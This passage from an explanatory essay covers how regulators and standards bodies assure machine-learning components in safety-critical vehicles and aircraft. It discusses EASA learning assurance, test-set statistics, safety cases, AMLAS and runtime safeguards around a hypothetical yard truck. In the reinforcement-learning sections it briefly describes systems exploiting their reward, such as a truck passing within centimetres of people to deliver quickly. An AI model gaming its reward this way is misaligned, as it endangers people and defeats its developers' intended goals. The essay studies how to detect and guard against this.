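Engineers start with the requirements on the learned component, which in EASA's scheme includes both the network and the ordinary software that prepares its input and processes its output. With the laser scanner, the truck had to react at 3.5 metres. If the camera takes ten images a second and the program waits for three of them to agree before it brakes, the truck covers another 1.5 metres in those 0.3 seconds, so the network has to recognise people from 5 metres away. The network must also fail less often than the 5 times in 10,000 demands that the yard calculation allowed for the whole braking function, because brake and camera failures count towards that limit.

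The developers then define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the component has to work. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the broader operational domain of the whole system. The yard's operational domain might include day and night, rain and light snow. The ODD adds details that matter to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from the truck's vibration. Some ranges depend on others. For example, the truck may have to drive more slowly after dark. The ODD can also be narrower than the operational domain. If the network performs badly in snow, the developers can exclude snow, but the truck then needs another way to stay safe when it snows. EASA therefore wants the component to monitor whether conditions are inside its ODD.

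Developers next set requirements for the data, covering its accuracy and resolution, how annotators should label it, where it comes from and how to protect it from corruption. The hardest requirements are completeness and representativeness. Data is complete if it covers the whole ODD. One way to check this is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the images in each. Four levels of light, five kinds of weather, six distances, five postures and four types of clothing make 2,400 boxes, so 100 images per box would take 240,000 images. Adding ten types of background would raise that to 2.4 million. EASA acknowledges that nobody could list every possible background, and expects that assessing completeness will usually take extensive expert judgement.

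Data is representative if conditions appear in it as often as they do in service. Representativeness can conflict with completeness. People rarely lie on the ground in a factory yard, so a representative set would contain very few images of people lying down, perhaps too few for the network to learn from. Developers can add examples to the training data, but the test data needs realistic proportions for the network's test error rate to predict its error rate in the yard.

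The developers divide the data into three sets. They fit the network's weights to the training set, compare versions of the network on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final assessment. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data point with the other two. This condition is weak for video, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. A careful developer would keep whole days, or whole yards, out of the training data.

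Before training, the developers record the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the measure of error that it minimises and the performance they will accept. They then train the network, check it on the validation set, adjust the settings and repeat. They also have to show that the process is reproducible, because a network's good performance is partly luck if changing a few training images or the random starting weights would have made it much worse.

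Verification uses the test set. Developers measure the error rate and try the network on noisy images, rare conditions, scenes from outside the ODD and adversarial images constructed to fool it. If the network fails, they may have to collect more data and train again. But once test results have influenced training, the test set no longer gives an independent measure, so they may also need a new test set. Because failing the test can create this much extra work, developers have good reason to find problems earlier.

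Developers usually train networks on powerful computers that would not fit in the truck. They then convert the trained network for a smaller processor, perhaps storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. A person whom the original network detected with a score of 0.51, just above the threshold, might score 0.49 after the conversion and go undetected. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold on the smaller processor. Developers can rerun the test set on the truck's processor and check that the results match within stated tolerances. In aviation, DO-178C still governs the program that runs the network. But EASA notes that its hardware guidance does not yet account for the peculiarities of graphics processors, on which many networks run.

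Finally, engineers test the component on its intended processor, and then with the real camera and the rest of the vehicle. Reviewers also recheck the data and training to confirm that the ODD was appropriate and that the test set covered it. EASA wants performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Tests in rain at night, on crouching people at night and on crouching people in rain would cover the three pairs, yet the network might never have been tested on a person crouching in rain at night. Unlike structural coverage, pairwise coverage still gives an assessor some information about the network.

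### Quantified generalisation

EASA's most mathematical objective requires applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rate developers observe and the error rate in operation. A generalisation bound is a limit on this gap that holds with a stated probability.

Some bounds use only the training data and the complexity of the model. EASA gives one based on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexibly a family of models can fit arbitrary labels. With n training samples and an accepted probability δ that the bound fails:

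gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n]

If d is 1 million, which is modest for a neural network, and the developers have 1 million images, the bound on the gap is about 0.83. A network with no errors in training could then be wrong about 83 percent of the time in the yard. The developers would need about 124 billion images to bring the bound down to 0.01. Real networks usually generalise far better than this, but the formula can't show it. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large models, and suggests bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity.

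Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound of this kind. If a network makes errors at a true rate p, and developers measure a rate of p̂ on n independent samples, then:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 99 percent confidence that the measured rate is within one percentage point of the truth, both ε and the right-hand side are 0.01. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) = 5.298 ÷ 0.0002 ≈ 26,500

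If the network misclassifies 2 percent of 26,500 test images, its developers can state with 99 percent confidence that the true rate lies between 1 and 3 percent. The number of samples grows with the square of the precision:

| Margin either side of the measured rate | Independent samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,060 |
| 1 percentage point | 26,500 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.65 million |
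| 0.05 percentage points | 10.6 million |

The margin in the last row equals the entire failure allowance for the yard truck. Bounds designed for rare errors need fewer samples than Hoeffding's, but they rely on much the same assumptions.

The samples have to be independent. At ten images a second, the truck could record 26,500 images in 44 minutes, but they would show the same few people on the same afternoon. The effective number of samples might be closer to the number of separate encounters. The samples also have to come from the conditions in which the truck will work, so a test set from July provides no guarantee for January, however large it is.

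The developers must also have finalized the network before they saw the test results. If they test 20 finished versions and choose the best, they need about 41,500 samples instead of 26,500 for the same guarantee, because each version is another chance for a misleadingly good result. If they use the test errors to decide how to retrain, even the larger sample doesn't give that guarantee. The labels must also be correct, because the bound is calculated from errors measured against the annotators' answers.

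Even if all of this holds, the bound applies only to the average error rate. If snow appears in 1 percent of images and the network fails on half of those, snow adds half a percentage point to that rate. But when a person walks in front of the truck on a snowy day, the network has an even chance of getting any given image wrong. Developers can calculate a separate bound for snow, but they need 26,500 independent images of snow for the same precision.

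The bound is therefore useful mainly for moderate error rates in conditions that developers can sample well. It also provides a clear reason for the rest of the W-shaped process, because an assessor can't trust the 26,500 images without records of where they came from, who labelled them and whether they influenced training.

### Aviation's rules and their limits

EASA is now turning its concept paper into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems it has to carry over into aviation. The proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled training examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal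 on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

The specifications are general and do not yet apply to any particular kind of aircraft or operation, which EASA plans to address in a second proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September.

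Some applicants have had to comply with the concept paper for longer than this suggests, although it was officially only guidance. In 2022, after applicants proposed to build neural networks into their systems, EASA issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*. This is a "special condition", a requirement that EASA adds when its existing rules don't cover a novel design. The condition requires those applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

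On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August. The additions include reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge (EASA, 2026). The proposal also extends the guidance to "Level 3" systems. The levels describe how much authority people hand over to the AI, not how dangerous a failure would be. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions, and at Level 2 it can act under a person's full oversight. At Level 3, it makes and carries out decisions with a person supervising remotely or not at all.

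Meanwhile, the aviation industry has been writing its own standard. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop it as a single document, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. It follows the W-shaped process and fits between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. If European and American regulators both accept it, manufacturers could follow one process for both, as they do with DO-178C.

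SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the standard's first edition as covering only supervised models that don't change after approval. Engineers still analyse the hazards of the whole function first, and can't use the standard if that analysis calls for level A or B. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors.

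As of early December 2026, the standard is still unpublished. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The target date has since slipped from June to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*. The supporting information, the worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are all targeted for June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was already concerned in 2025 that the standard might come too late for its rulemaking.

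In the second issue of the concept paper, EASA says it is initially excluding learned components from levels A and B because operational experience is limited and applicants lack means of compliance for several difficult objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, it accepts only level D. For ground-based air traffic control, EASA excludes the two most critical of its software levels, whereas the draft of ED-324 excludes only the most critical one.

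The exclusion of levels A and B still appears to hold. The proposed third issue had not replaced the second by September 2026, and EASA's announcement of it mentions new techniques and greater autonomy but no higher assurance levels. However, the proposal could soften the restriction. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, it includes a reduction of one assurance level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. If the final text allowed a level B function to drop to level C, a learned component could perform it with the ban unchanged.

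This trade is reasonable in some cases. A network that warns pilots about small aircraft nearby may prevent collisions even if it misses some aircraft, and a rule that keeps it out of the cockpit doesn't make anyone safer. But developers would have to estimate the benefit before they had much service experience, and they have an incentive to estimate it high.

### Cars and harm without a fault

Carmakers had to deal early with accidents in which nothing breaks. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a coding error. But a camera system can brake hard for the shadow of a bridge, or fail to recognise a person carrying a sheet of plywood, while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". They arise when some condition triggers a limitation of the design,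 such as poor recognition of partly hidden people. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to drive well on its own.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. If developers discover the plywood problem in testing, it becomes a *known unsafe* scenario, and they can add training images, install another sensor or restrict where the car drives, then test whether the change worked. *Unknown unsafe* scenarios are harder to address because nobody can write a test for something they haven't thought of. Developers have to search for them by driving long distances, varying conditions at random in simulation and studying incidents after release.

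This approach suits learned components well because it doesn't assume a complete specification and treats ignorance of road conditions as a hazard to reduce, although the standard applies to conventional software too. It is hard to decide when to stop testing, because a long drive without surprises may mean that few dangerous scenarios remain, or that the test drivers kept to quiet roads in good weather. Developers set acceptance criteria and validation targets in advance, but they have to justify the numbers themselves.

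ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI development. It covers hardware faults and errors in developing a learned component, as in ISO 26262. It also covers outputs that are inadequate even though nothing has malfunctioned, as in ISO 21448. Developers therefore don't have to settle whether a network that fails to detect people in raincoats is faulty or merely limited. They derive safety requirements for the AI from the vehicle's hazards and turn them into measurable properties. They specify, collect and check the data in a separate lifecycle, test the trained model and monitor it after release. They also have to assemble an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

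The steps in ISO/PAS 8800 resemble EASA's, but it has no comparable ban on learned components at the higher integrity levels. It also does not set an error rate or a number of test images. A carmaker can therefore use it for more dangerous functions than an aircraft manufacturer could attempt under ED-324, but has more to justify case by case. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard but must eventually convert into one or withdraw.

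### ISO/IEC TS 22440 for industry

General industry is further behind. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that describes properties, risks and methods. It contains no requirements, so a developer can't claim conformity with it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is planned as a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 depends on TS 22440 for "class II" AI.

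BSI says a joint group from an AI committee and a functional safety committee is developing the series. Its examples will cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. They apply to all types of AI, with more detail on machine learning, and discuss in general terms how security threats affect safety. Until the series is finished, a truck manufacturer that wants a neural network inside the braking function has to negotiate much of the evidence with an assessor.

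### Does a good process produce a good network?

A developer could complete every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a poor network. Developers expect some errors to remain in a learned component however careful they are. An assessor who reads that the developers labelled the data carefully learns that they removed one source of error, but not how many errors remain. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a similar worry about ED-324 and would prefer more evidence about the finished model.

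Supporters can answer that learning assurance already requires such evidence. EASA asks for the error rate on the test set, a check of the generalisation bound and tests of robustness, and for the results to be used in the safety assessment of the whole system. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise call their approach "performance-based". The process also makes the measurements credible. A reported error rate of 1 percent means little if half the test images were also in the training set, and the assessor can find that out only from the records.

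I think that this answers the objection for moderate error rates, where a test set of practical size can confirm the result.

The test set can't verify much lower rates, so the assessor has to rely on the process. That process has far less service history than the decades behind DO-178C, and nobody has shown how much each step contributes to safety. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B is consistent with these gaps.

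The steps are also less prescriptive than they look. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for the ODD and related concepts, but that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them. One developer could divide a yard into 240 boxes and another could divide the same yard into 24,000, and both could claim complete data. The steps therefore largely lose the advantage of a fixed rule, which is that the assessor doesn't have to judge the developer's reasons. That advantage may return as committees gain experience and agree on methods for particular uses, such as detecting people by camera.

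Better training can't remove every error either. In some images a crouching person looks like a sack, and training on more images of the same quality won't resolve the ambiguity. DGUV, the German accident insurance association, argues that engineers can reduce this uncertainty only at the system level, for example by adding sensors. EASA's framework allows for this with a separate set of objectives for mitigating the risk that remains after assurance.

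### Frozen models and changing products

Most of these documents are written for models trained on labelled examples, with training finished before approval. The second issue of EASA's concept paper excludes reinforcement learning and any learning in service, and the first edition of ED-324 is narrower still. Products are moving in another direction. Tesla and Wayve, for example, train large end-to-end networks to drive.

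The W-shaped process is harder to apply to such a network. Engineers can't write requirements for a person detector if the system has no separate one. The data may be recordings of human drivers, with no labels marking the correct answer. Testing changes too, because each steering decision affects what the camera records next. A network that imitates recorded drivers well on individual images may still let the vehicle drift out of its lane after a series of small errors.

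In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from rewards that its developers define. There is no fixed training set to inspect. Errors in the simulator or the rewards can teach the system the wrong behaviour, as wrong labels do in supervised learning. If the truck earns a reward for quick deliveries and loses points only for collisions, it may learn to pass within a few centimetres of people.

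Supporters of learning assurance have a fairly good reply on testing. Developers can freeze a model after training it by any method, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on that method. They would count each journey as one sample and record whether it ended safely. At ten minutes each, 26,500 independent journeys would take about 4,400 hours, which is practical in simulation and expensive on real roads. Simulated journeys would support a claim about the yard only if the simulator resembled it closely enough. For the earlier steps, engineers could write requirements for the simulator and the rewards as they now do for data, and EASA's proposed third issue starts to extend the framework to reinforcement learning.

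Frequent updates are harder to handle. A retrained network is a new model, and test results for the old one don't automatically apply to it. If the developers studied those results while preparing the update, they also need new test data. A carmaker that releases a version every few weeks would have to collect independent test sets at the same pace or accept weaker guarantees. An aircraft manufacturer that changes its software every few years could collect new test sets for each version much more easily.

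A company that builds a product on a large pretrained model may not know what data the supplier used. Without that information, it can't check the data for completeness or show that its test images were absent from the training set. EASA requires an impact assessment before a developer reuses a trained model, which must cover whether the original and new ODDs are compatible and whether adequate technical documentation exists. The supplier of a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet may have no ODD to compare. Developers can still collect new test images after the model's release, which at least ensures that those images weren't in the model's training data. According to mefby, the proposed third issue would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, but only under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance.

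## The case for a written safety argument

Rules about data and training have to specify the steps developers must follow, and committees take years to agree on those steps, as the delays to ED-324 show. Supporters of goal-based requirements expect rule-writers to keep falling behind, so they want the developer to state what "safe" means for a particular product and use, argue that the product achieves it, and show the argument and its evidence to an independent assessor. The document that contains all this is called a safety case.

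Britain began moving toward written safety arguments, or safety cases, long before today's AI systems. According to NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, British safety laws struggled to keep up with new technologies until the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a general goal without specifying how to reach it. Companies then needed a way to justify that their activities were safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) also links safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, nuclear plants, oil companies and armed forces now use them.

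### A short case for the yard truck

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck stops before it reaches a person". Evidence includes test results, failure data and review records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the context consists of the definitions and assumptions the claim depends on.

The evidence in most safety cases makes a claim likely without proving it, so a good case also records challenges to its claims. Hawkins distinguishes *rebutting* a claim from *undercutting* it. If the developer claims that the network detects people in rain, a video of the truck driving at someone in the rain rebuts the claim. Finding that the annotators recorded the wrong weather for half the test images undercuts the claim. The network may still work in rain, but the test no longer gives much reason to think so.

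Suppose a neural network replaces the laser scanner. The top-level claim might be that automatic braking is acceptably safe in this yard, in daylight and rain, at up to 5 metres per second. "Acceptably safe" means no more than 5 accidents per 100,000 years of operation, as in the earlier calculation.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Hazard log, reviewed by yard workers | Nobody considered a parked truck that hides a person |
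| People step into the truck's path at most once in ten years | Site records, fence, walkways | The records cover a quiet period |
| Brakes, camera and computer fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands | Failure data on similar parts | Those parts worked in a drier climate |
| The conventional code contains no dangerous errors | Reviews, traceability and coverage for SIL 3 | The requirements may be wrong |
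| The network fails on at most 4 in 10,000 demands | Staged encounters with the truck | Real encounters may look different |

If all five claims hold, braking fails on at most 5 in 10,000 demands, which is the limit calculated for the yard assuming one demand every ten years.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from staged encounters to real ones. The developers could hire actors and record 11,500 encounters without a miss, which would support the last claim with 99 percent confidence if the encounters were independent and typical of the yard. But the actors would know that a truck was coming. A worker who steps backward from behind a pallet while looking at a phone would look different to the camera, and no number of similar staged encounters would correct for that.

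Developers often draw such a case as a tree, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Hawkins recommends keeping three kinds of argument apart. The risk argument covers whatever directly causes or prevents a hazard, such as the brakes. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the evidence, such as the annotators' training. Operational arguments cover what must happen after delivery, such as the site manager enforcing the speed limit. Mixing them makes the main argument hard to find in a very long document.

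### UL 4600

UL 4600 applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit separate from the certification company UL, now publishes the standard. The first edition appeared in April 2020. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

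The standard prescribes what the safety case must address and leaves the design of the vehicle to the developer. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, describes it as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. These range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each clause contains a requirement followed by prompts, which the standard grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The grades resemble those in ISO 26262's tables but apply to topics instead of techniques. For example, a developer has to explain what happens when mud covers the camera, but may answer with a washer, a second camera or an automatic stop. Developers can skip topics that don't matter for their vehicle.

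The development team assesses the technical content of the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, says that an independent assessor then audits mainly whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, and the developer need not publish any of the case. This independence is rather weak for a method that relies so much on someone raising objections.

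The standard itself, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. It excludes the risks of relying on a human driver to supervise or take over, and it leaves most of information security to other standards. It also goes out of date, though more slowly than a list of techniques would. According to the guide, an update was expected every year or two, but the third edition is now more than three and a half years old.

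UL Standards & Engagement reports that Gatik, which runs delivery trucks for retailers such as Walmart, already bases its safety case on UL 4600. It also reports that a bill in the US Congress would require a safety case for autonomous trucks.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

UL 4600 covers a whole vehicle, whereas AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps developers write the part of the safety case about a learned component. The University of York published AMLAS in 2021, and the journal version is *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025). Each of the six stages of AMLAS produces evidence and a piece of argument, and developers combine the pieces into a safety case for the component.

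AMLAS assumes supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into AMLAS-RL, a version for reinforcement learning.

| Stage | AMLAS | What AMLAS-RL changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assign safety requirements to the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements on the model | Requirements cover sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the whole system |
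| 3. Data | Specify and collect data for development, testing and verification | Plans for training, testing and verification replace the three data sets |
| 4. Learning | Train models, test them and select one | Developers also record the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests on data kept from the developers | Tests target dangerous situations and signs that the system exploits its reward |
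| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the whole system and log its errors | The log records the sequence of events before each error |

The stages cover much of the same work as EASA's W-shaped process. The main difference is that developers have to write down why each result supports the safety claim, which gives an assessor specific reasoning to dispute.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The case covers only clear daylight on rural roads with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, yet it needed 34 items of evidence. One requirement limited missed pedestrians within 50 metres to 7 percent of images. Another limited false detections within 80 metres to 0.1 percent of images, because unnecessary braking can also cause deaths.

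On the verification images, the network missed only 0.18 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it produced twice as many false detections as allowed. The team therefore added a second network to reject images unlike the training data. This cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the share of nearby pedestrians missed to about 3.2 percent, about 18 times the earlier rate. SMIRK then met both requirements. An assessor can see this trade-off in the published safety case and ask whether it was worth making.

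The 7 percent limit also deserves a challenge, because Borg and colleagues adapted their limits from earlier research and checked them in simulation, but did not derive them from a tolerable accident rate. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car hit the pedestrian at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second, but SMIRK still passed because the requirement was to start braking.

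The simulator also made the task easier. The road contained only what the team had put there, so the network had few chances to mistake something else for a person.

### A reinforcement learning case that failed its own tests

Imrie and colleagues tried AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle earned rewards for approaching its destination and lost points for hitting an obstacle or entering unsafe zones. It had to reach its destination on at least 60 percent of missions before running out of energy, collide on no more than 10 percent, and spend no longer than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

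| Result | Developers' tests (1,000 missions) | Independent random tests (500) | Independent tests starting near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Collided | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Ordinary tests suggested the vehicle met every requirement, but it failed two when the independent team started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advised going back to stage 3. This is a good result for the method, because the developers had not seen the plan for the independent team's tests and could not train for them.

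The accepted results also have problems. With 1,000 missions, a success rate of 60.2 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. The requirement limited the time in unsafe zones on any one mission, but the tests reported an average across missions. A vehicle that spent 32 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and none on the rest would average 16 steps but break the limit half the time. The published argument doesn't address either problem, though an assessor with some statistical training should catch both.

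### Systems that change after approval

A conventional safety case assumes that engineers understand the system they built. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons this assumption fails for large general-purpose models. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Many of its tasks have no agreed correct answer to test against. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that built a product on it.

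Lee and colleagues offer templates for such cases. One kind of argument is that the system adds no risk compared with whatever it replaces. A truck manufacturer could argue that the network hits no more people than human drivers did, but would need reliable records of how often the drivers hit people. Another is that a model cannot cause a certain harm, which holds only until somebody finds a better way to draw out its abilities. To cope with updates, Lee and colleagues would link claims to live measurements and revise the case with every new version. They applied the approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders, where a mistake is much less likely to injure anyone than in a vehicle.

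ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for the higher levels of vehicle automation, so *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to deal with the probabilistic behaviour of learned components.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor who accepts a safety case still has some doubt about it, and researchers have tried to calculate how much. The simplest method assigns a probability to each claim and combines them. Suppose that an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the five claims about the yard truck. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all five hold is:

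0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The figure depends on the assumption that the claims are independent. It could be as high as 0.95 if all the doubts have one cause, such as a careless test team, and it is 0.75 if no two claims would ever be wrong together. Bayesian networks and other more elaborate methods can represent these dependencies, but someone has to estimate them. The figure also depends on how finely the case is divided. If the developer divides the same case into 20 claims and the assessor gives each one 95 percent, the result drops to 0.36, although the truck is no more dangerous.

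Even a high figure may not be reassuring. Let c be the confidence that the argument is right and q the probability of failure on demand if it is wrong. Then:

P(failure on demand) ≤ c × 0.0005 + (1 − c) × q

With c at 99 percent and nothing known about q, the bound is about 0.0105, or 21 times the target. If another safeguard limits q to 1 in 100, the bound is about 0.0006, only slightly above the target. Limiting the damage from a mistaken argument can therefore help more than raising confidence from 99 to 99.5 percent.

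Other researchers avoid a single confidence figure. In "eliminative argumentation", which Hawkins discusses, developers list the reasons to doubt a claim and gain confidence as they eliminate them. Counting eliminated doubts would give a number, but a trivial doubt would count as much as a fatal one. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses where the uncertainty in such arguments comes from and proposes extensions that "may go some way" to reducing it. For now, a confidence figure is mostly useful for showing which claim needs more work, and is a poor basis for approving a truck.

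### The Nimrod and the trouble with arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 producing, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

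*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work on it would have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that 40 percent of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the fatal one. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and few knew it existed.

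Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson think the method itself is flawed, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports their argument and tend to overlook evidence against it. This bias is stronger if the system is already built, since a serious objection would then mean an expensive redesign.

Hawkins responds by making objections part of the writing process. After each level of the argument, developers list significant challenges and deal with them before continuing. They can show that a challenge is mistaken, change the design or argument, justify confidence in the evidence, add an operational rule, or monitor for the problem in service. In an insulin pump example, a report of allergic reactions reveals a hazard missing from the log. The challenges stay in the document so later readers can judge the answers.

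This would probably have helped with the Nimrod, where a simple question about fuel and hot pipes might have been enough. But the developers still choose which challenges to list. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified example but doesn't test whether teams that use it find more hazards.

Independent review is the other usual safeguard, but the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave cites the York researcher Tim Kelly's observation that a safety case needs one person skilled enough to write it and another skilled enough to challenge it, and that the second is often missing. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. People who can challenge a safety case are harder to find when the system has learned components, because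 they need to understand the vehicle, the network and the statistics.

Safety cases are also expensive and hard to compare. Two truck manufacturers can define "acceptably safe" differently, divide the argument differently and keep both documents confidential. Borg and colleagues found industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to a public case for fear of liability, even though SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Templates and prompts make cases more alike, but they also make it easier to fill in the sections without thinking. Haddon-Cave complained of such repetitive, mechanical cases. He recommended short documents, written in-house with the help of operators and maintainers, and wanted to rename them "risk cases". He still wanted to keep safety cases, and told an audience in 2017 that they were invaluable when properly used.

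Supporters' best answer to the charge of bias is measurement in service, because it can show that the developer was wrong. The yard case assumes that someone steps in front of the truck once in ten years. If so, the chance of two or more such events in the first year would be about 1 in 200. A site manager who logs two has good reason to reopen the case, even if the truck braked perfectly both times. The log can expose a false assumption before anyone gets hurt, but only if workers report near misses and the company has agreed in advance what will make it act.

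Nobody has good evidence on how much safety cases reduce accidents. *Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues) sets out the research needed, including a clear account of how a safety case is supposed to help and studies of whether it does. Good evidence is also lacking for prescriptive standards, although DO-178C at least has the accident record of software developed under it.

### Interactions and probabilities

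A written argument can cover hazards that no component standard assigns to anyone. UL 4600 allows developers to include infrastructure, support services or a whole team of vehicles in the safety case. York's eight-stage guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments (SACE) makes the AMLAS case for a neural network part of a wider case for the system in its surroundings, according to the University of York. A later York framework, the BIG argument, extends the case to the social setting, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

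But the argument covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. Suppose two trucks from different manufacturers work in the same yard. One correctly stops for a pedestrian, but hides that person from the other truck's camera until it is too late to brake. Each manufacturer's safety argument could be sound for a truck working alone. An argument for the whole yard could cover this hazard, but the site operator would have to write it, and would first need a hazard analysis of how the trucks and people affect one another.

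Safety cases suit probabilistic behaviour better than a rule that requires correct code, because a claim can include an error rate, the conditions in which it holds and the level of confidence in it. For the yard truck, people still have to decide whether 5 accidents per 100,000 years is tolerable and whether the actors resembled real workers closely enough. The site's workers may answer differently from the manufacturer, which is a good reason to involve them before the truck arrives.

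## The case for surrounding learned components with conventional safeguards

The hardest claim to support in the yard truck's safety case was that the network fails on at most 4 in 10,000 demands. Many engineers would rather design the truck so that its safety case doesn't need that claim. In their design, the network drives, but a short conventional program can override it. They can build that program, its sensor and the brakes to existing standards. If these work, a mistake by the network delays a delivery instead of injuring someone.

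This also makes frequent updates easier, because retraining the network doesn't change the program that limits it, so most of the evidence behind the approval still holds.

### How the safeguard takes over

Engineers call the usual arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such methods, describes an unverified controller, a verified decision module with a switch, and a verified safety controller. On the yard truck they would work as follows:

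1. The learned controller takes in camera images and sends steering and speed commands.
2. The runtime monitor reads the distance to the nearest object from a laser scanner and the truck's speed from its wheels. It does not use the camera.
3. The switching rule compares that distance with the distance the truck needs to stop, plus a margin.
4. If the object is too close, the switch disconnects the network and the verified fallback applies the brakes in full.

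With the same response time and deceleration as before, a truck moving at speed v needs this distance to stop:

0.2v + v²/10

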